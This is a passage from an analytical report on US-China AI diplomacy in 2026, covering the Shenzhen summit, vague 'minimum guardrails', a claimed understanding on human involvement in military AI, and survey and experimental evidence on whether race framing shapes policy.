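Trump and Xi met again on November 19, during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies in Shenzhen. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) described hand-holding and a brief hug, along with unresolved disputes over AI chips and export controls. Three days earlier, the Commerce Department had restricted Chinese companies' use of American chips in other countries.

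According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), the presidents agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. Trump said that they had discussed superintelligence and were both very interested in it, but had not discussed a definition. Given his vocabulary, he could have meant that he and Xi talked about machines far more capable than people, or only that they talked about AI.

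"Guardrails" is just as vague. The word could refer to testing models before release, to keeping instructions for biological weapons out of them, or to the nuclear rule that Biden and Xi agreed on in 2024. "Minimum" suggests that whatever the presidents had in mind would not burden companies much. Still, in mid-September Trump had written that the only guardrail America needed was a strong and smart president. By November he was willing to say that he had agreed on some with Xi, though so far only his statements have changed.

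China's account of the meeting does not confirm the guardrails. In Xinhua's Chinese-language readout, Xi says that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination, guard against AI's safety risks, and ensure that AI always remains under human control. Xinhua's official English version, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), translates the sentence faithfully. But both versions present it as Xi's own view. The only agreement either version records is an action plan for the relationship as a whole, and neither says whether the plan will include AI.

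Human control of AI had been a theme of Xi's July speech to foreign guests in Shanghai, and he raised it directly with Trump at this meeting. It was a small part of the meeting, though. In the Chinese text, his sentence on AI comes after drugs, the return of illegal migrants and telephone fraud, which he listed as areas where cooperation was already working.

In the Chinese version, Trump asks for more cooperation in "farm products, energy and super intelligence." The English version keeps his wish for stable relations but leaves out the list. Xinhua translates "super intelligence" as *chaoji zhineng*, but uses the ordinary term for AI, *rengong zhineng*, when Xi speaks. Chinese officials thus kept each president's vocabulary, as they had in September. But *chaoji zhineng* is also the Chinese title of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, so a Chinese reader who had not followed the renaming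 could reasonably conclude that Trump wanted to work with China on AI beyond human ability.

Neither version mentions chips, although the American rule was three days old. Xi asked only that the two sides address each other's concerns in trade. Beijing probably wanted to keep relations between the presidents calm and let its ministries complain about the rule. It may also have concluded that Trump would not reverse the rule at a summit.

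### The military statement

The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said on CNBC that Trump and Xi had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, AsiaOne reported. Faisal (2026), in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, quotes him as adding that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions." Bessent insisted that this had nothing to do with competition between the two countries.

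If both governments meant it, Bessent's rule would go well beyond the one from 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's covers conventional war, including missile strikes on airfields and attacks by large groups of drones. Its wording is also much vaguer. "Involved" is weaker than "control," the word Biden and Xi used, because an officer who watches a screen while a system picks targets is involved. "Major" is undefined, so a commander could argue that each drone in a swarm of a thousand carries out a minor action.

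The first half of Bessent's statement is also too broad to take literally. Many warships carry guns that can detect and shoot at an incoming missile automatically, because a sailor would be too slow. The software in such a gun could well count as AI under the American legal definition. Neither navy will switch these systems off, so a usable rule would have to distinguish defense against a missile from the decision to start a battle.

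The evidence that China agreed is thin. The 2024 rule appeared in both governments' readouts, while this one comes from a television interview with a Treasury secretary. Neither Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting mentions military AI. Nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

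Bessent's account could be accurate even though one readout does not mention the rule. After the 2024 meeting in Lima, China's main readout left out points that a longer Foreign Ministry statement confirmed. Xi's demand that AI always remain under human control is also consistent with Bessent's account. Bessent may have turned a general remark by Xi into a specific agreement, or Chinese officials may have preferred not to publish a rule that could bind their own military. Until Beijing puts the rule in writing, it is safest to treat it as an American description of a conversation.

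### Results by kind

The table sorts the year's results by what they would require of the two governments.

| Result | Kind | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calling AI "super intelligence" | Words | Both sides agreed | Respects the term but writes "AI" |
| "Minimum guardrails" | Words, until someone defines them | Trump announced them | Not in the Shenzhen readout |
| Regular dialogue on AI | Channel | Confirmed in September | Confirmed in May and September |
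| Alerts about AI incidents | Channel | Confirmed in September | Confirmed in September |
| People involved in major military actions | Rule | Bessent's account only | Not in the Shenzhen readout |
| A cap on the speed or capability of AI | Limit on development | None | None |

The two channels are the only results that both governments put in writing. They also require the least in advance, since a government can attend a meeting or install a telephone without changing what its companies build. Using the alert channel could put a government at a disadvantage later, because reporting its own laboratory's failure would give a rival useful information in exchange for safety. Such a report would be better evidence of concern about AI than any statement from the three summits.

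The channel would help only a little with a slowdown. Officials who had reported accidents to each other would know whom to call and might trust each other's technical judgment more. Alerts might also convince leaders in both countries that the danger was real, which warnings from American executives have not done in Beijing. But alerts are voluntary, and a limit on development would need checks that work even when a government wants to hide something. Nothing agreed in 2026 gives either country the right to inspect the other's laboratories or data centers.

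Bessent's position shows how far the talks were from limiting AI development. He did more than any other American official to create the channel, but in November he still argued that American laboratories had to keep their lead. He could hold both views because the two governments were cooperating on reporting accidents, which a country can do without slowing down or changing who is ahead.

The dialogue was supposed to meet again in November. The Chinese readout from Shenzhen mentions neither that round nor the incident channel, so it leaves unclear whether the round took place. Trump and Xi are due to meet for a fourth time at the G20 summit, which the United States hosts in Miami in mid-December. A joint definition of an "incident" or a named office in each capital to answer alerts would be a modest result there, but it would make the September wording something officials could use.

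## What explains the difference, and whether wording changes outcomes

In September 2026 the two governments published matching sentences about AI that used different nouns, and the incident channel they created has two names but works the same way under both. Governments can evidently cooperate despite using different terms. But this doesn't explain why American officials talk about a race while Chinese officials talk about industry, or show whether either habit has changed what the governments do.

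### The eight cases side by side

The table compares what each speaker said with what followed.

| Case | Speaker | Framing | Action taken | Did word and deed agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race talk in Washington | Presidents, Congress, AI companies | Race, often joined to catastrophe | Chip controls, looser federal rules, no state AGI project | Partly |
| Plans of July 2025 | White House | Race | 61 of 103 recommendations complete or partly carried out by August 2026 | Mostly |
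| | Chinese government | Development | Aid projects and a new international body | Mostly, except on safety |
| AI Plus | State Council | Development | Adoption targets, subsidies, purchasing rules | Yes |
| Chinese warnings about loss of control | Xi and standards bodies | Catastrophic risk, as one part of security | Voluntary frameworks; binding rules mainly on content | Weakly |
| Chips and alliances | Commerce Department | Race | Wider controls, but also licenses for the H200 | Partly |
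| | Chinese officials | Development, with the containment reading | Fewer American chips, more Chinese ones | Yes |
| Geneva and Lima, 2024 | Biden and Xi | Risk, narrowed to nuclear weapons | A one-sentence promise without inspections | Outsiders cannot check |
| Slowdown appeal | Amodei and other company heads | Catastrophic risk, within the American lead | Anthropic committed to outside evaluators; OpenAI briefly delayed a model | Partly |
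| | Trump | Race | No limit on speed; later support for some outside checks | Mostly |
| Summits of 2026 | Trump and Xi | "Risks and benefits" | A dialogue and an incident channel | Too early to tell |

Officials in both countries followed through most on what they said about spreading or selling AI, and least on what they said about catastrophe. Neither government limited how capable its own country's models could become, however it described AI. The promises that both presidents put in writing required them to give up little.

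A few decisions don't fit this pattern. In June 2026 Washington cut foreigners off from Anthropic's latest models, which hurt an American company for the sake of security. It also offered China hundreds of thousands of H200 chips, which is odd if the two countries are in a race. Beijing restricted imports of chips that Chinese labs could have used. Because these decisions involved sacrifices, they are a harder test of any explanation than the speeches are.

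### Ahead or behind

One explanation is that the United States is ahead in AI and China is behind. American officials worry about losing their lead and describe a race, while Chinese officials ask for openness and a right to develop. Bessent's belief that the American lead makes talks possible fits this explanation, as does Beijing's objection to "technology barriers." Ordinary people seem to reason similarly about trade. Schweinberger (2022) ran parallel survey experiments in both countries and found support for the idea that citizens of a declining power are more critical of economic cooperation with its rival than citizens of the rising power are.

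But a country that is behind can also see itself as racing. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev promised to catch up with and overtake the United States in producing meat and milk. Being ahead or behind also doesn't explain American chip policy. The United States was ahead under both Biden and Trump, yet Biden's officials used the race to justify withholding chips and Trump's used it to justify selling them.

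### Who pays and who lobbies

Differences in funding explain more. Brookings attributes American progress in AI largely to private investment and Chinese progress to state planning. Investors in a company that loses billions have to believe in an enormous eventual return, and AGI is the largest one they are offered. Chinese planners have to show results in factories and hospitals within a few years. The publication Transformer compares the roughly $2 billion that Zhipu has raised, including from its share sale, with the $13 billion that Microsoft alone invested in OpenAI. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI told Transformer that a diffusion strategy suits China's strong industry, plentiful sector-specific data, and mid-level talent.

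This account fits AI Plus well but is less convincing for the biggest American spenders. Edelman pointed out on the Brookings podcast that much of the money for data centers comes from established technology companies' advertising and other revenue, so these companies have less need to raise funds with a story about AGI. The account also doesn't easily explain the American plan of July 2025, in which the White House wrote about slow adoption much as a Chinese official would, even though private money was still paying for American AI.

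Lobbying helps explain why the word "race" is so common in Washington. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," Samm Sacks told Transformer. Companies also have good access to the Trump administration. Trump appointed Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at Andreessen Horowitz, and Michael Kratsios, a former managing director at Scale AI. Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund.

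But companies cite the race to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic wants tighter chip controls so that China cannot lead, while Nvidia calls the controls "misguided" and argues that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Lobbying therefore explains the use of the word "race" better than it explains the policy. It also does not easily explain why Trump refused a slowdown in September 2026, when the heads of several leading AI companies endorsed one. Nvidia's chief executive opposed a slowdown and may have had more influence than they did, but an explanation that identifies the important lobbyist only after the decision predicts little.

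### What the Party allows people to say

The Communist Party's control of public debate probably explains why Chinese official texts sound so alike. Xi's words on awareness of risk appeared in the standards committee's framework within two months. The state planning agency compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet in the *People's Daily*, according to Transformer. An official who thought the atomic bomb was a better comparison would have trouble saying so in the same newspaper.

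The evidence for this explanation is mostly indirect, since outsiders can't see what officials would have written without the controls. Control also explains why Chinese statements are so uniform better than it explains their content. The Party could just as easily have promoted a race to AGI, and it does allow competitive language, such as Xi's talk of the "high ground" in 2018. It has also let company founders say that they want AGI, and two prominent Tsinghua scientists signed a call to ban superintelligence. The explanation fits worst with Chinese warnings about losing control of AI. Censors could have kept that subject out of public view, but Xi raised it himself.

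### The people who fear extreme risks

In the United States, people who worry about extreme AI risk had money and positions in or near government. The foundation Coefficient Giving funded the research organizations CSET and RAND, as well as a fellowship that placed AI specialists in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. This helps explain why Biden's officials already had terms like "short timelines" and "decisive strategic advantage" when ChatGPT came out.

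China has a similar but smaller community, which the Carnegie Endowment traces to a few scientists in the late 2010s. High-level Chinese figures later joined the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in Britain and a global statement on extinction risk. Their participation made safety a respectable policy subject, "though secondary to accelerating economic growth." Advocates with foreign contacts then developed the China AI Safety and Development Association, a body for talks with other countries. Chinese experts therefore had access to many of the same ideas as their American counterparts, who differed mainly in having rich donors and a government that hired them.

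This explanation fits the Biden years best. Trump officials who dismissed the idea that AGI was imminent kept talking about a race, so the language stayed in use after the people who had supplied much of the reasoning for it lost influence.

### What the public wants

People in China are much more positive about AI than people in the United States. Malay Mail (2026) reported that in the Ipsos AI Monitor 2026, 85 percent of respondents in China said AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 38 percent in the United States and 55 percent on average. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* found that Americans were the most likely of people in 32 countries to expect AI to make their economy worse. Most Americans described AI's current effect on society as mixed, while 35 percent called it negative and 10 percent positive.

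The best comparison of what people want governments to do comes from Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. They surveyed 14,239 adults in seven countries in December 2025, including 2,036 in China and 2,012 in the United States. Each person chose between pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI, which varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether government or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. Across all seven countries, people chose a proposal that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than one that put innovation first. The other two features mattered about a quarter as much.

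A second survey, *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), asked 9,000 people in nine countries, including 1,000 each in China and the United States, about six military uses of AI that differed in how deadly they were and how much autonomy they gave the AI.

| Question | Survey | China | United States | Other countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More benefits than drawbacks? | Ipsos 2026, in Malay Mail | 85% yes | 38% yes | 55% on average, all countries |
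| Safety or innovation first? | Lundgren and Tallberg | Safety, but the gap could be chance | Safety | Safety in all five |
| Government or companies in charge? | Lundgren and Tallberg | Government | Government | Mixed |
| National or international rules? | Lundgren and Tallberg | National | No clear preference | International in all five |
| Least acceptable military use? | Jungherr and colleagues | Fully autonomous lethal force | The same | The same in all seven |

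Chinese people are enthusiastic about AI but also support regulating it. Lundgren and Tallberg also asked how far people agreed "that AI requires regulation," and agreement was highest in China, Britain and the United States. The Chinese preference for national rules fits poorly with the theory about leaders and followers, because one might expect a follower's citizens to want international rules that bind the leader.

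Americans' answers about AI leadership depend heavily on whether the question includes a trade-off. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72 percent of 2,000 respondents rated the importance of the United States leading in AI at 6 or higher on a scale from 0 to 10. In June 2026, 43 percent told the Pew Research Center (2026) that American leadership was extremely or very important. But when voters had to choose, Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* found that most preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. A year earlier, Change Research's *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation* found that 62 percent favored strict rules even if they slowed innovation, while 20 percent favored fewer rules.

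Two other polls had similar results, though their sponsors had a stake in the answer. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for oversight, worded several questions in more than one way in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) and found that support for oversight persisted. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) describes a poll that a coalition of artists commissioned. Neither poll contradicts RAND's result, because people can want their country to lead and still accept a smaller lead for the sake of safety.

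Public opinion fits Beijing's emphasis on development, but it can't explain Washington's choices. Trump rejected a slowdown even though most Americans think AI is developing too fast. Part of the reason may be that senior officials have different priorities from the public. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people with high education, high income and professional jobs, a description that fits most senior officials, cared less about putting safety first than others did. Only 31 percent of Americans trust their own government to regulate AI, the lowest share in any country surveyed, according to The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns*. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites a survey in 25 countries in which a median of 53 percent trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, 37 percent trusted the United States and 27 percent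 trusted China.

Chinese polls need more caution than American ones. Respondents who suspect officials might see their answers have a reason to sound positive, and state media have described AI favorably for years. This probably distorts answers about an app less than answers about whether the government should be in charge. Online panels also tend to miss older and rural people.

More detailed evidence on Chinese fears is limited and dated. The Jamestown Foundation's 2024 *Survey* found that students at elite Chinese universities ranked misaligned AI last among possible causes of human extinction, behind nuclear war, climate change and pandemics, and that 60.7 percent said AI would not develop safely without cooperation between China and the United States. When a reader questioned its comparison with Western opinion, one of the people behind it acknowledged that there was far less data from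 China. The students also answered two years before Mythos and the Hugging Face incident.

### If words mattered, and if only interests did

If framing affected policy independently, a change in wording would sometimes change policy even when interests stayed the same. Governments would also sometimes reject a useful deal because it was described in the wrong terms. If interests alone determined policy, officials would choose words to suit decisions they had already made, and would change those words without changing the policy.

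The renaming of AI fits the second pattern, but it is a weak test because Trump wanted better publicity, not a new policy. The history of the chip controls also suggests that interests matter more than wording, since the word "race" was used to justify one policy and then its opposite.

One narrower belief, that AGI was near, did change along with chip policy. Biden's officials expected AGI soon, and Transformer notes that the case for cutting off China's chip supply weakens if AGI isn't the goal. Trump's advisers doubted that AGI was near and favored selling chips. Their doubt may have led them to favor sales, or it may have been convenient because they already wanted to sell.

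The 2024 talks are better evidence that wording matters. The two governments' interests barely changed between the fruitless talks in Geneva and the narrow agreement in Lima, although in that time the United States held an election and the presidents became involved.

Abiri thinks that describing AI as a race reduces international efforts to statements of principle that can't be enforced. The "minimum guardrails" of November 2026 fit that prediction, but two governments that didn't want to limit themselves would have produced something equally vague without any talk of a race.

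In 2026, events had a clearer effect on policy than wording did. The Trump administration was still talking about winning when it restricted Anthropic's models in June over weak safeguards. Interests, including security, explain most of the large decisions in the eight cases. Wording seems to have had a smaller influence, mainly on which agreements were easy to reach and whose advice sounded reasonable. That influence can't be measured from these cases, because they cover only two countries and many things changed at once.

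### Experiments on race and risk wording

Experiments can separate the effect of wording from that of interests, because researchers randomly assign what each person reads. The most relevant one appeared in January 2019 in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. Americans read one of three short articles or none. One article argued that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China. Another warned that an arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war and quoted Elon Musk. The third gave the same warning but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people. All participants were then asked whether they agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI, and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China even if that meant giving up some of its advantages.

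Only the article with Musk's warning changed opinion measurably, reducing agreement with more military investment by 27 percent. None of the articles clearly changed support for cooperation, and the one about staying ahead of China had no clear effect on views of military investment either. Before the articles, the researchers had told every participant, including those who read none, that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning. The experiment therefore compared kinds of race talk and could not show what people would have thought without any. Oddly, the other warning about war did not change opinion measurably, which is a reason not to rely heavily on the 27 percent figure.

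Many participants saw no conflict between racing and cooperating. Answers to the statement about racing were almost unrelated to answers to the one about cooperating, with a correlation of −0.05. Politicians who call for both are probably closer to public opinion than theorists who say the two are incompatible.

A more recent test suggests that evidence persuades better than authority. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) describes two rounds of tests of messages about catastrophic risk. The first script cited warnings by Musk, Altman and Amodei, and it convinced liberals fairly well but not conservatives. The second replaced those warnings with a simple account of the Hugging Face incident, and the firm found a "sizable persuasive effect." The rounds took place weeks apart, while news of the incident was spreading, so the news may explain some of the change.

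Other studies of risk messages have similar weaknesses. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed 89 people before and after a discussion at Harvard of a book that predicts extinction if anyone builds superintelligence. Among those new to the subject, 60 percent raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it. Among self-described experts, none raised it and 20 percent lowered it. The study had no comparison group, the audience had chosen to come, and Soares co-wrote the book.

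Hardly anyone has tested how wording affects policymakers. In 2021, researchers randomly assigned all of the roughly 7,300 state legislators in the United States to receive different emails about AI, along with an invitation to a webinar. LSE's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024) reports that stories drew as much interest as expert information. The experiment measured interest in an email or a webinar rather than votes, and state legislators do not negotiate with Beijing.

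No published experiment appears to have tested the same wording about an AI race or catastrophe on people in both countries and compared the effects. Lundgren and Tallberg asked the same questions in both countries, but they varied the policies, not the way they described AI. Schweinberger's parallel experiments were about trade. Zhang and Zu came closest on technology in *International Competition and Technological Preferences*. They planned to survey 2,200 people in each country but have reported only a pilot with 199 Americans. The pilot asked whether the government should encourage or restrict a technology, and respondents gave an advanced technology an average of 3.5 if it was American and 2.6 if it came from a competitor. Cheng (2026) found that messages presenting foreign technology as a national threat made people feel less warmly about a foreign AI system. Both results show that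 people judge AI partly by where it comes from, but they don't show that calling AI a race makes people oppose a slowdown.

*Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* reports the only experiment that directly tests whether talk of conflict makes cooperation seem more likely. The pilot had 42 participants, all from one online group, which is far too few to settle the question.

### How talk of a race could create one

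Some argue that talk of an AI race can create one even if neither government wants it at the start. In this account, American officials say that China is racing to AGI and, believing it, tighten chip controls and speed up American labs. Chinese officials conclude from this that the United States wants lasting dominance, and they put more money into domestic chips and larger models. American officials then point to this spending as proof that they were right.

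Secrecy and uncertainty make this more likely. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that estimates of its capabilities are often wrong. Officials who cannot measure a rival's capabilities will rely more on its statements. Money can have a similar effect. Oldenburg and Papyshev summarize an argument by Bareis and Katzenbach that grand official stories about AI create a "lock-in," because investments must produce returns and promises must be kept. A government that has justified a trillion dollars of data centers by the need to win a race will find it awkward to say later that there was no race.

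Warnings of catastrophe could reinforce the same cycle. Jungherr and colleagues expected people who saw AI as risky to oppose its military use, but those people were more supportive of it. The researchers suggest that some respondents may have seen military AI as a strategic necessity. A survey can't show which belief came first, but the result is a reason to doubt that people who fear AI will call for restraint.

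In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), paired players repeatedly chose between safe development and unsafe development, which moved them ahead faster but built up a risk. Raising the maximum risk from 10 percent to 60 or 90 percent made no clear difference to their choices. The paper attributes unsafe choices to early habits, the opponent's behavior and fear of falling behind. If officials react similarly, showing them a higher probability of disaster would do less to encourage safe development than reassuring them about the other side. However, each player's risk affected only that player, whereas a runaway AI would threaten both countries. Every player was also in a race, so the experiment cannot show how much more safely people would have chosen without one.

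### The Chinese criticism, and the reply

Chinese officials and state media make a version of this argument themselves. At Davos in January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned that "reckless competition" among countries would produce a "gray rhino," a large and obvious danger that people ignore. The quotation comes from *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to superintelligence development and so has reason to look for encouraging statements.

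The fullest statement is *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), an essay by Edemilson Paraná that the state-run magazine Beijing Review published days after the Washington summit. Paraná objects that a race between self-contained national teams is a poor description of AI, which depends on scientists, companies and supply chains that cross borders. He also calls race stories "performative," meaning they can bring about what they describe. If each side assumes its restraint will let the other get ahead, both have a reason to accelerate. He compares the result to a security dilemma, in which each country's defensive steps look threatening to the other.

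*Beijing Review* published the essay in English, and Chinese officials write more openly about competition when they address each other, as they did in the five-year plan. Paraná may still be right, but if American officials dropped the metaphor, that would not stop Chinese officials from using it.

The usual reply is that the rivalry would exist however it was described, and Paraná largely accepts this, since he calls the technological rivalry real. RAND's survey supports the reply. Americans who knew more about AI cared more about leading in it, but they were no more or less worried about China leading. RAND concludes that the worry comes from wider feelings about China. Chinese opinion similarly reflects wider views of the United States, which a better word for AI would not change. In a 2025 poll, most Chinese respondents saw American economic competition and a possible conflict over Taiwan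 as major threats, according to OPB's *Chinese public is divided over whether to seek global dominance* (2025). In CISS's *2025 Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2025), respondents believed that the United States was trying to contain China but still supported trade with it.

But the self-fulfilling argument is mainly about what the rivals compete for. Two hostile countries could compete over robots, exports and chip factories without either rushing to build a system it might not be able to control. Talk of a decisive race to AGI could turn a long commercial and military rivalry toward building such a system.

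American talk of an AGI race does not seem to have led the Chinese government to join one so far. Such talk was well established in Washington by 2024, yet in 2026 China's five-year plan barely mentioned AGI and the government was still turning away American chips. The plan's brief mention of AGI may still be a sign of growing interest. Chinese labs may be responding to American pressure more than their government is, though they would have commercial reasons to build better models anyway.

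Race talk could also weaken people in China who want safeguards, as the participant at the Shanghai meeting complained. That effect should show up in Chinese safety rules rather than in chip imports, but the standards committee's frameworks became more detailed between 2024 and 2026, when American race talk was loudest. The frameworks are still voluntary, and nobody can tell whether they would have become binding sooner if Washington had avoided the word "race".
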